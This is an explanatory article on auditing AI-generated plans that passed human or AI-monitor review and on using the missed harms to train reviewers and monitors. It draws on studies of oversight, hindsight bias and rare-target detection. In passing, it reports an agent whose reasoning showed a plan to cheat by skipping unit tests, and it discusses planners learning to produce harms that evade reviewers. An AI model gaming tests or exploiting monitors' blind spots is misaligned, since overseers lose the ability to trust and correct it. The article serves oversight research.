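# Learning from missed harms: training human reviewers and AI monitors on the plans they wrongly approved

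## What is a missed harm, and how is it discovered?

A missed harm, or miss, is a harmful plan or action that passed review. When an organisation lets an AI system draw up plans (such as a purchasing scheme, a staff rota or a software change), it usually wants a person, another AI system or both to check each plan before anyone carries it out. Some plans pass the check and later hurt somebody. These misses seem useful for teaching. An organisation can collect them in a case library with comparison cases, train its staff on them, draw up a checklist of red flags (observable features of a plan that have accompanied harm in the past), and retrain the AI models that screen new plans. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) credits the study of incidents with safety improvements in aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, but adds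 that AI still lacks both the institutions for consistent reporting and the methods for interpreting the reports.

In an invented example, a hospital network with a few large hospitals and many small clinics wants to spend less on supplies. It uses a planner, an AI system that developers select or train to propose plans or actions that score well. The planner proposes consolidating the network's many suppliers into three. A reviewer, the person who approves or rejects a plan before anyone carries it out, reads a summary with the forecast savings and the delivery times for the large hospitals. A monitor, an AI model that reads plans and flags what looks harmful, raises no alert. The reviewer approves the plan, and the savings arrive on schedule.

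Eight months later the network runs an outcome audit, which compares approved plans with what they actually caused. The auditors find that the savings came from shifting shortages onto the small clinics. The three remaining suppliers fill large orders first, so the clinics wait when stock runs low. The summary never mentioned the clinics. The harm type, meaning the mechanism this case shares with others, is shifting a burden onto people the report leaves out.

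Review can also produce false alarms, which are harmless plans or actions that it flags. A reviewer who rejects everything will never miss a harm but will be useless, so describing a reviewer or a monitor takes two numbers. The miss rate is the share of harmful items not flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items flagged. Suppose the network reviews 1,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful. If review flags 60 of the harmful plans and 90 of the 900 harmless ones, the miss rate is 40% and the false alarm rate is 10%.

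False alarms can be very common when the question is whether something might do harm. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) compares an AI judge of clinical AI decisions with a clinical reference standard. The judge rated 50.0% of the decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the reference standard. Even if the judge caught every decision rated potentially unsafe under the reference standard, it also flagged more than a third of the others.

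Miss rates are easy to measure if somebody plants the harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a study with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can ask its user's permission before it acts. Partway through a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command in it. The testers approved it in 910 cases, a miss rate of 86.4%. An automated classifier, which is a monitor in the sense used here, let through 116 of the same commands, or 11%. Anthropic ran the study itself and published it to explain why it was making the classifier the default, and the study concerns single commands. Users seem to look harder at whole plans, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents and only 3% of individual permission requests. But the miss rate can't be calculated from that 39%, because nobody knows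 how many of the approved plans did damage, and the hospital network doesn't know this about its own approved plans either.

### Why review misses a harm

An audit can establish that review missed a harm without establishing why, and the reason decides what the network ought to fix. The clinic shortages could have slipped past in four ways:

1. The evidence was not in the file. Nobody had asked the clinics anything, and no document in front of the reviewer mentioned them.
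2. The evidence was there but the reviewer did not notice it. A table deep in the appendix listed delivery priority by order size, and the reviewer stopped at the summary.
3. The reviewer noticed it and misjudged it. She read the table and assumed that every clinic kept enough stock to wait.
4. Somebody flagged it and somebody else overruled them. The reviewer objected, and the finance director approved the plan anyway.

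This division is a practical one and its lines blur in places, but experiments with AI agents show parts of it quite clearly. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve people supervised an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site. In most of the wrong runs, the agent never scrolled down to the examples in the appetiser section, so the record of its work showed the section's header and little else. Even a supervisor who reads the whole record carefully won't find the missing recipes in it. One participant did notice an error and decided it was acceptable, which is a small case of the third kind, or a fair judgement if the error didn't matter much.

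Participants in a larger experiment both overlooked and misjudged defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered a silent defect, meaning code that passed the available checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants were warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they still left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Some had run only generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others had misread evidence of the defect.

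Reviewers overlook more harms when they are fatigued. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes people who click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. The results of the planted-command study fit this, since testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

Overruling a reviewer who spotted the harm is a different failure from missing it, because the review itself worked. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) makes a related distinction in its taxonomy of agent failures, between errors that nobody notices in time and problems that somebody recognises and tries to stop, override or escalate without restoring human control.

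Training can improve attention and judgement, so it can help a reviewer who skipped the delivery table or one who read it and drew the wrong conclusion. Some evidence suggests that skill matters here. In the coding experiment, beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects and advanced programmers resolved 57.1%. Those groups had only six and seven people, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and the correlation does not show that skill caused it. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

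But training can't show a reviewer a table that isn't in the file. A good course might teach her to ask which sites the summary leaves out, which would help, but she will get an answer only if someone has collected the clinics' data and has to hand it over. That requires a rule about what every file must contain. Training also does nothing for the reviewer whom the finance director overruled, since she was right the first time. In that case the network needs to change who has authority, for instance with a rule that an objection holds the plan until the clinics have replied. Monitors have the same limits, since retraining gives them no new documents to read and no power to stop a plan.

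So if auditors blame all four failures on reviewer error, they will send people on courses they don't need and leave the files and the approval rules unchanged. Sorting the causes accurately takes some care, because auditors who already know about the shortages will think the appendix table was easy to notice (hindsight bias).

### Which misses come to light

All of this assumes that the network finds out about its misses. It can record only the harms it discovers, and some are much more easily discovered than others.

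Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise it as an AI failure, a record of it has to survive, and that record has to reach a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's scope. Biases at the different stages multiply, so a modest disadvantage at each one can become a large one overall. If the filters are independent, for example, a harm with a 90% chance of passing each one reaches the database 53% of the time, while a harm with a 60% chance reaches it less than 5% of the time, about an eleventh as often.

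An internal audit doesn't depend on journalists or database editors, but a harm still has to pass the early filters for the audit to find it. Someone at a clinic has to notice that supplies run out more often than they did last year, someone has to connect this with a purchasing decision made elsewhere in the network months before, and there has to be a record.

The harms that reach incident databases tend to be sudden and conspicuous. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a fatal self-driving car crash, which a database will very likely contain, with a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes until its owner quietly replaces it, without anyone having named the pattern. Definitions partly explain this. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), the two databases behind its analysis both define an incident as a single event, so harms that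 accumulate without one precipitating event are unlikely to appear. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges the same gap, saying that growing dependency and subtle persuasion are likely under-counted. More generally, *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says that accumulated incident data typically reflect reporting behaviour more than occurrence. These public databases draw mostly on the press. A hospital network with good internal records should do better, but its records would probably be skewed in the same direction.

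An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Of the network's 1,000 plans, 40 harmful ones passed review. Suppose 20 of these do quick, visible harm, which the network discovers 80% of the time, and the other 20 do slow harm, which it discovers 10% of the time.

| | Quick harm | Slow harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful plans approved | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Chance of discovery | 80% | 10% | |
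| Known misses | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Unknown misses | 4 | 18 | 22 |

Misses are evenly split between quick and slow harms, but 16 of the 18 known misses are quick. A course built from the known cases will therefore teach eight quick harms for every slow one. The clinic shortages would be one of the two slow cases that happened to be discovered.

The recorded ratio of quick to slow harms is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of their discovery rates, which is eight here. If slow harms were eight times as common as quick ones, the network's files would show equal numbers of each. This skew also makes improvements look larger than they are. If training halved the quick misses and left the slow ones unchanged, known misses would fall 44%, from 18 to 10, while actual misses would fall 25%, from 40 to 30.

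### Selective labels and verification bias

Statisticians know one form of this problem as selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant, so the known outcomes depend on the judges' decisions and aren't a random sample. Plan review has the same structure. The network sees what approved plans did but never what rejected plans would have done, so it can seldom confirm a false alarm. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that one is trying to improve.

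The second form is verification bias, which Begg and Greenes analysed in medical testing in 1983. Doctors mostly give the definitive test to patients whose first test looked abnormal, so they learn little about the patients whom the first test wrongly cleared. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 people are screened for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of those have a biopsy, and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 turn out to have cancer. Among biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But applying each group's biopsy results to the whole group gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the scan caught roughly 67 of 117, or 57%. The miss rate,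 which in plan review would be the share of harmful plans that were approved, is therefore about 43% rather than 9%.

The hospital network can underestimate its miss rate in the same way. Review flagged 60 harmful plans, and the network knows of 18 that were missed. Even if it classifies every flagged plan correctly, it will compute a miss rate of 18 in 78, or 23%, when the true rate is 40%.

The network can't reliably correct for this by scaling up its known cases, because it doesn't know what fraction of slow harms it discovers. Even if it knew the fraction was one in ten, its 2 known cases would give an estimate of 20, but chance might have turned up one case or three instead, giving 10 or 30. Cronin and Vickers found this instability in the standard medical correction. In their example, changing the number of known false negatives from two to one, a difference of a single patient out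 of 500, moves the scan's corrected detection rate from 77% to 87%. The usual correction also assumes that only the first test's result decides who gets verified. That assumption fails for approved plans, where discovery depends on the kind of harm the plan does. Random audits avoid this problem by checking plans whether or not anyone has complained.

A skewed sample can teach something false, which is worse than leaving gaps. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms, using only patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test. The models learned to predict which patients would then have a stent or bypass. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The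 models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among the catheterised patients, but 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients, for whom the outcome was a serious cardiac event within 30 days. Because the outcomes differ, the size of the drop means little, but a score below 0.5 means that the models tended to rank the patients who went on to have such events as safer than those who did not.

They explain that a patient with a normal-looking ECG gets the invasive test only if something else is worrying, such as symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore go along with disease, and a model that is given only the ECG learns a link that does not hold for other patients. Something similar could happen in plan review. If the network audits plans with spotless summaries only after a clinic complains, its audited cases will contain many spotless summaries that hid a harm, and a monitor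 trained on those cases could learn to rank safe plans as riskier than harmful ones. This is an analogy from cardiology, and how much it would distort a real monitor's rankings depends on how the network chooses which plans to audit.

The larger worry is that training on known misses prepares reviewers and monitors for harms that have already surfaced, while optimisation pressure may push the planner towards harms that no audit has yet found. Optimisation pressure is the tendency of search or training to favour plans that score well, including plans that score well because nobody sees their harm.

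## What should a library of missed cases record?

How well training on known misses carries over to new cases depends partly on what the hospital network records about each miss. The obvious entry for the clinic shortages is one sentence saying that the network consolidated its suppliers and the small clinics ran short. Nobody could practise on that entry, because it reveals the harm before the reader has looked at the plan. It also omits the information the reviewer had, so nobody could use it to judge whether she should have caught the problem.

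### One entry, field by field

The most important field is the file exactly as the reviewer had it, including the summary, the appendices in their original order and the monitor's result, with no highlighting or later documents added. If the software opened on the summary and put the appendix behind a link, the entry should keep that arrangement, because it affects what a person notices. The network has to save this copy on the day of approval, because one pieced together eight months later may well contain papers the reviewer never saw.

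Material that existed at the time but never reached the reviewer belongs in a separate folder. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan recommend in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that developers and deployers keep an agent's activity logs, system documentation and information about its tools so that investigators can request them. They cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning plainly showed that it planned to cheat by skipping unit tests. If the hospital planner's log mentioned longer waits at the clinics and the summary left them out, the auditors would know that the reviewer missed the harm because the file was incomplete, and they would know what to add to it.

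The outcome goes in a third place, which readers can open only after recording their own decision. It covers which clinics ran short, what they lacked and for how long, and how the auditors traced the shortages to the plan.

Each entry should also record the cause of the miss: evidence missing from the file, evidence overlooked, evidence misjudged, or a warning overruled. To tell these apart, auditors need each person's verdict as well as the final decision. In *Breast cancer missed at screening; hindsight or mistakes?*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2023) looked at how radiologists had read women's earlier mammograms. The odds of a missed interval cancer, one that appears between screening rounds, were 3.0 times as high when the radiologists had disagreed and 6.3 times as high when they had agreed on a positive. The second estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 17.5), but it suggests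 that some misses occur after somebody's suspicion is dropped, which an entry recording only the final approval would not show.

The auditors should also record when the evidence first gave reason to ask about the harm and when it was first enough to establish it. Suppose the appendix held the delivery-priority table, but no document gave the clinics' stock levels. On the day of approval, the table would have given a well-trained reviewer reason to ask about the clinics, but it couldn't establish that they would run out. Five weeks later, late deliveries and empty shelves showed that they had. A check at that point could have stopped the harm about seven months before the audit found it.

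Auditors will sometimes doubt that the plan caused the shortages, because clinics run short for other reasons too. They should grade their confidence and write "unknown" instead of guessing. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Agent Incident Registry* for 487 public records about AI agents. They grade 457 as high confidence and 30 as medium, and mark the records in which it is debatable whether the agent itself acted. Among the records in which an agent acted, 33% involved real harm, and leaving out the debatable ones changed the figure only to 32%. A second person checked all their labels but could see the first person's answers, so they report no measure of agreement. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion on the cause of a miss should hide the first auditor's answer from the second.

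Each entry also needs matched harmless plans. One might consolidate laboratory supplies into three suppliers, with similar savings, an equally clean summary and the same kind of delivery table as the missed plan, but with a contract that guarantees small sites equal priority. Without such plans, a trainee could get every case right by rejecting everything. The matches should also resemble the missed plan in length, format and date, or trainees may learn to spot the harmful plan by an irrelevant difference. Someone also has to audit the matches, because a plan that nobody has complained about may be another undiscovered miss.

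### How abstractly to describe a miss

Someone also has to decide what kind of case the clinic case is. The same facts fit descriptions at several levels of generality, and the description a reader learns affects which plans they will recognise later.

| Level | Description of the miss | What a reader might recognise later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface feature | The plan cuts the suppliers to three | Another supplier consolidation | Applies equally to harmless consolidations |
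| Mechanism | The plan saves money by shifting a burden onto sites that the summary leaves out | A staff rota that moves the night shifts to the clinics | The reader has to work out who is missing |
| General principle | A good forecast can hide a harm | In theory, any harm | Gives the reader nothing in particular to look for |

The network can check the wording of a description against the matched plans. The description should fit the miss but not its harmless lookalike. "Cuts the suppliers to three" fits both, and so does the warning about good forecasts. The mechanism fits only the harmful plan, since the laboratory contract protects the small sites. So the network should probably index its library by mechanism, and keep the surface features for quick searches and the principle for introducing new staff to the topic.

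An index by mechanism also shows where tests have gaps. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a test set of 1,054 cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Despite their number, the cases covered only three of the registry's twelve attack surfaces. They also all involved an attacker, while the registry held 92 safety failures that no attacker had triggered.

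The drawback of recording a mechanism is that the auditor has to infer it and could be wrong. Anyone can count the suppliers in the plan, but "shifting a burden" is an explanation the auditor reached after learning about the shortages.

### Hindsight

Knowing how things turned out affects nearly every judgement in the entry. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) is the classic demonstration. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a last sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of the four groups. On average, students who were not told how the war ended gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, and those told that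 the British had won gave it 57.2%. Across six versions of the experiment, naming an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

Asking people to set the outcome aside hardly helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened, and the gap was still 9.2 points. In a third, students guessed what others who didn't know the outcome had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. That task is similar to an auditor's task of judging what the reviewer should have thought.

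Beliefs about the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one version of the experiment, students rated this fact's relevance at 4.28 out of 7 if they knew no outcome, 5.78 if they believed the British had won and 4.11 if they believed the Gurkhas had. An auditor who knows the outcome may likewise record the delivery table as decisive evidence when it was one unremarkable page among many.

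FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's results, with 890 participants, and two failed attempts. It would be unwise to assume that his 10.8 points apply to hospital audits.

A related error is outcome bias, where people judge a decision by its result even when they know the exact odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 short medical cases and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and adds five years of life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the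 outcome was good. Each student saw both versions of a case, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and also found that outcomes affected their ratings.

Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can be fair evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A crash, for example, is some reason to suspect that the pilot ignored a warning. That is another reason to save the original file. Once the auditors have everything the reviewer had, they learn nothing more about the quality of her decision from the shortages, although the network still learns something about consolidation plans in general.

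Radiology has the closest parallel to a plan audit, because reviewers can look at the old images again. In the Mayo Lung Project of the 1970s, doctors screened male smokers with chest X-rays every four months. When Muhm and colleagues reviewed the films in 1983, they found that 90% of 50 cancers in the outer parts of the lung were visible on at least one earlier X-ray. Giles Maskell, who describes this result in a 2018 column for The BMJ, argues that some of these misses, perhaps most, were "impossible errors", which a reader could find only by knowing where the cancer would later appear. AuntMinnie's *Misses on mammo range from typical to nonspecific findings* reports on a breast screening study in which an expert compared old and new mammograms from 493 patients and could see the cancer on the old ones in 286 cases (58%).

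The expert in such a study may be honestly describing what she sees. Schill, Gray and Brady (2023), in *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists*, showed 34 radiologists mammograms under varying amounts of visual noise and asked whether each contained a mass or a calcification. On the noisiest images, they scored 0.60 if they had started with the clean versions and 0.55 if they had started with the noisy ones, where 0.5 is guessing. The effect is small, but it suggests that knowing the answer changes perception as well as opinion. Even a fair-minded auditor who knows about the shortages may therefore be unable to read the delivery table as she would have read it before them.

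### Blind re-review

The remedy is to ask people who don't know how the plan turned out. The network mixes the original file with other missed cases and with harmless plans, removes the outcomes, and gives the whole set to fresh reviewers. Each reviewer approves or rejects every plan and writes down why. The auditors then use the reasons to count how many reviewers caught the clinic problem, because a reviewer who rejects the supplier plan for its legal wording has not caught it.

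Radiology reviewers count considerably fewer missed cancers when they are blind to the later mammogram. Harvey et al. (1993), in *PREVIOUS MAMMOGRAMS IN PATIENTS WITH IMPALPABLE BREAST-CARCINOMA*, examined the earlier mammograms of 73 patients who were later diagnosed. Blind readers saw evidence of cancer in 30 of them (41%). Readers who also had the later mammogram saw it in another 25 (34%). Most of these extra findings were asymmetric densities, a sign so vague that missing it may not have been an error.

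*Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005) compared several ways of reviewing the same cases. Six radiologists reviewed 231 interval cancers, mixed with 117 cancers that screening had caught and 373 normal cases. Working alone, they classed 46 of the interval cancers (19.9%) as missed when blind and 83 (35.9%) when informed. When at least four radiologists had to give a score of "probably benign" or higher, the number was 39, and when the required score rose to "probably malignant", it was 3 (1.3%). An organisation that chooses its rule after seeing the results can therefore make its miss count much higher or lower, so the network should fix the rule in advance. The study recommends using both blind and informed review for learning. This seems sensible because people can discuss a subtle sign much better once somebody has pointed it out, as long as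 nobody treats that discussion as a verdict on the original reader.

Even blind reviewers usually know they are taking part in a special exercise, and nearly half the cases in that study were cancers, far more than in ordinary screening. Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006), in *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, inserted old films into radiologists' daily work under new identifiers, never more than one at a time. The radiologists classed 3 of 21 cancers (14%) as missed, compared with 6 (29%) in the standard exercise, where readers knew it was a review. This was a pilot study, and the difference was only three cancers. Still, the method would suit plan review well if the network can disguise the names and dates and make sure that nobody carries out a disguised plan that a reviewer approves.

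Suppose ten fresh reviewers read the supplier plan. Two reject it because of the clinics, and one rejects the harmless laboratory plan for the same reason. Eight of the ten have then made the same decision as the original reviewer. Punishing her would be unfair and would teach everyone else to keep quiet about their own misses. If nine of the ten had caught the problem instead, the evidence would have been plain, and a course would mostly teach reviewers what they already know. Something about her situation would then deserve attention, such as the number of plans she had already read that day.

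The low count is harder to use in deciding whether training would help. The file may not have contained enough evidence, in which case the network has to change it, or the delivery table may have been enough but nobody had learned to read it. The network can test this by teaching the mechanism to another group, using other cases, and giving them the same mixed set. If seven of ten now catch the supplier plan and still only one rejects the laboratory plan, the evidence was usable and the training helped. If seven reject both, the course has made people more suspicious but no better at telling the two plans apart.

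Ten reviewers can't settle much about a single case. Two catches out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 51%, so the network should pool many cases before it draws conclusions about its training. It should also be cautious about giving the job to an AI auditor that has read the whole entry. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites work by Matsuura and colleagues in which language models' comparisons of clinical timelines shifted with the outcome, much as people's do. An AI model has one practical advantage, because the network can start a new session that contains only the original file, but this works only if the outcome wasn't in the model's training data.

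### What existing collections hold

None of the best-known collections was built for this purpose, though each has something to copy. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes confidential, voluntary reports from pilots and others who work in aviation, who can describe what they saw and believed at the time. But they write from memory, which can be distorted by knowing the outcome. In a study Fischhoff mentions, people made predictions about President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the USSR. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the things they believed had happened. A hospital reviewer should therefore record her reasons when she approves a plan, rather than reconstruct them for a later audit. Kumar and colleagues note that ASRS merges several reports of the same event into one incident and states that its reports can't be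 used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend.

Radiologists hold peer-learning meetings on cases where the original report and a later finding disagree. These meetings have the best record of what the reader saw, because the scan is in the archive. A column in The BMJ describes a recurring kind of case, in which a spot that nobody reported on one scan turns out to be a metastasis on the next. The group sometimes concludes that nobody could have detected it on the first scan without hindsight. That conclusion is useful, but everyone in the room already knows how the case ended, so it would be firmer if someone who didn't know the outcome had read the first scan before the meeting.

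Public AI incident databases mostly record what happened and to whom. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) describes the fields of two of them. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a title, a description, a date, the alleged developer and deployer, and the parties allegedly harmed. AIAAIC, a collection of incidents and controversies, adds fields such as the sector, the technology and its purpose. Neither has a field for what an approver saw, or a structured field for causes. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) finds only six compatible fields between the two, so combining them would be difficult. The OECD's monitor builds its entries from clusters of news stories. One entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, consists of an AI-generated summary and explanation,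 labels for industry, stakeholders and type of harm, and the related articles.

Little of this is the databases' fault, because journalists seldom obtain the approval file. Kumar and colleagues included fields for an agent's safeguards and for whether the agent got past them, but their sources covered these so poorly that they left control outcomes out of their analysis. Their main sample of 336 records contains very few cases like the hospital's. Among systems that need a person's approval before acting, it has one attack or attempted attack in real use and one safety failure without an attacker. An organisation that wants to learn from its own approvals will have to keep its own records.

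### The sealed part

The network should reserve some of the library's entries for testing and keep them out of training. A reviewer who has discussed the clinic shortages in a course will reject the supplier plan next time because she remembers it, and a monitor trained on the case may do much the same. Neither result shows how they would handle a plan they haven't seen. The network should choose these entries at random as soon as the audits finish, before anyone has picked out the good stories for teaching.

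A miss and its harmless lookalikes have to go to the same side of the split between teaching and test cases, and so do multiple records of one event. Duplicates are common, and Kumar and colleagues merged 115 of their 602 candidate records for this reason. If the network taught one version of the clinic case and sealed another for the test, the test would partly measure memory.

Public cases make poor sealed cases for the same reason. AIID publishes weekly snapshots of its database that anyone can download, so a monitor built on a general language model may have been trained on them.

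Access should depend on what each person does with the library. Auditors need complete entries. Trainers need the open part, with the outcomes, and reviewers should first see each open case without its outcome. A custodian who neither teaches the reviewers nor builds the monitor should hold the sealed part, release files for tests, and report only the scores. The planner's developers should get neither the sealed cases nor the reviewers' written reasons, because a planner trained on them could learn what reviewers look for and what they overlook. Once people have discussed a sealed case openly, the custodian should move it to the open part and seal a new one in its place.

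## Do human reviewers improve by studying past misses?

There is little direct evidence on whether reviewers improve by studying past misses. No controlled trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained people on audited misses and then tested them on new AI-made plans. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), 230 people with programming skills compared pairs of plans for repairing harm that a computer agent had caused. They knew about the harm from the start, so their choices can't show whether they would have noticed it. Dissanayake and colleagues found that experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, but this doesn't answer the question, because people seldom find out from everyday work what they missed.

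The closest evidence comes from people who search X-rayed luggage, read medical scans or fly airliners. They get better at what they practise, but the improvement carries over to new cases only under some conditions.

### Why people miss rare targets

Most plans that reach a reviewer are harmless, and this alone makes her more likely to miss the harmful ones. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, gave 12 observers an artificial baggage-screening task. The observers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and about four times that share when only 1% did. In the 1% condition, each observer searched 2,000 images containing roughly 20 targets.

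Professionals also show the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it in people who had just finished training. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, reported that security professionals fail to detect fake IDs when the fakes are rare.

To see what a course could fix, it helps to separate two ways in which a reviewer can change. Her sensitivity is how well she tells harmful plans from harmless ones. Her criterion is how much suspicion she needs before she flags a plan. A common measure of sensitivity is

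d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of harmful plans she flags, F is her false alarm rate, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. The invented hospital network's reviewers flag 60% of harmful plans and 10% of harmless ones, so their d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. The table compares them with three other groups.

| Reviewers | Harmful plans flagged | Harmless plans flagged | d′ |
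|---|---|---|---|
| As they are now | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Less suspicious | 40% | 4% | 1.5 |
| More suspicious | 80% | 24% | 1.5 |
| Better at telling plans apart | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |

The last two groups catch the same number of harmful plans, but the more suspicious group flags 216 of the 900 harmless plans, while the more sensitive group flags 90. If a course reports only how many harmful plans its graduates catch, readers can't tell which of these results it produced.

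Rarity seems to act mainly on the criterion. In a 2007 study by Wolfe and colleagues, also with simulated luggage, misses rose as targets became rarer, while false alarms fell and sensitivity changed little. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* cites an earlier meta-analysis by Horowitz that reached the same conclusion, though a few studies have also found changes in sensitivity. Attention matters too. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reached the conclusion in its title after comparing searches with targets in 10% and in 50% of trials among 60 people from the general public. Knowing what a delivery table can hide won't help a reviewer much if their mind is wandering when they see one.

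Rewards can reduce this effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when targets had unequal rewards than when the rewards were equal. But when reward and prevalence conflicted, prevalence affected people's searches more. The hospital could give its reviewers extra credit for catching rare kinds of harm, but this probably wouldn't cancel out the effect of seldom seeing them.

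### Do bursts of frequent targets help?

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people detect rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that detection rose only with a burst of trials in which targets were common and observers learned after each answer whether they had been right. The burst also increased false alarms, so at least part of the gain may have come from observers becoming more willing to report a target.

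Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea again with 102 students who looked for a letter T among L-like shapes. Targets appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials, and the students got no feedback on those trials. One group also did 50 extra trials in the middle of the session, half of them with a target, while the other did 50 extra trials scattered through the session, all with a target. In both groups, a red circle marked the target after each extra trial that had one. Both groups found more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials than they did in a session without the extra trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

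A second experiment tested whether this benefit carries over from one letter to the other. In it, 160 students searched for either a T or an O. Students whose extra trials all contained the same letter got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. The more often a letter appeared in the extra trials, the more the students improved at finding it.

Eye tracking in a third experiment, with 32 students and 24 items on the screen, helped explain why. The extra trials changed where students looked first. If most of those trials had contained an O, students looked first at the round shapes. But they inspected about as many items before giving up as they did without the extra trials (16.8 on average, against 16.5). A reviewer who has just seen a run of burden-shifting plans might similarly look first at the delivery table and pay no more attention than before to the security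 appendix.

The fourth experiment tested how much the feedback contributed. Among 81 students, the hit rate for the letter that appeared in 80% of the extra trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the letter that appeared in the other 20%, it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Students got better at spotting the common letter even without feedback, so much of the improvement seems to come from seeing a target more often. But only students who got feedback improved on the less common letter. Becker and colleagues recommend giving feedback, partly because a person who misses a practice target and never learns that it was there gains nothing from it.

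### Threat image projection

Many countries require their airports to use a version of this method called threat image projection. The software inserts a picture of a gun, a bomb or another threat into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, they immediately see a message that the threat was artificial. The authorities also use the results to monitor individual screeners, and those whose monthly scores fall below a set standard have to take remedial training.

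Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that didn't. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But US rules treat the performance data as sensitive security information, so outsiders can't easily check how well the system works or which settings work best.

A good score on inserted threats may also overstate the screeners' skill. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* sampled 600 such images from a European airport where screeners caught 88% of the inserted threats on average. The screeners may have been very good, or some of the images may have looked artificial. The study asked 51 professional screeners to look for signs that the images were artificial, such as visual artefacts and threats in places where no real one could be. Reviewers could recognise a planted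 plan in the same way, for example because it uses last year's prices or mentions a department that has since closed.

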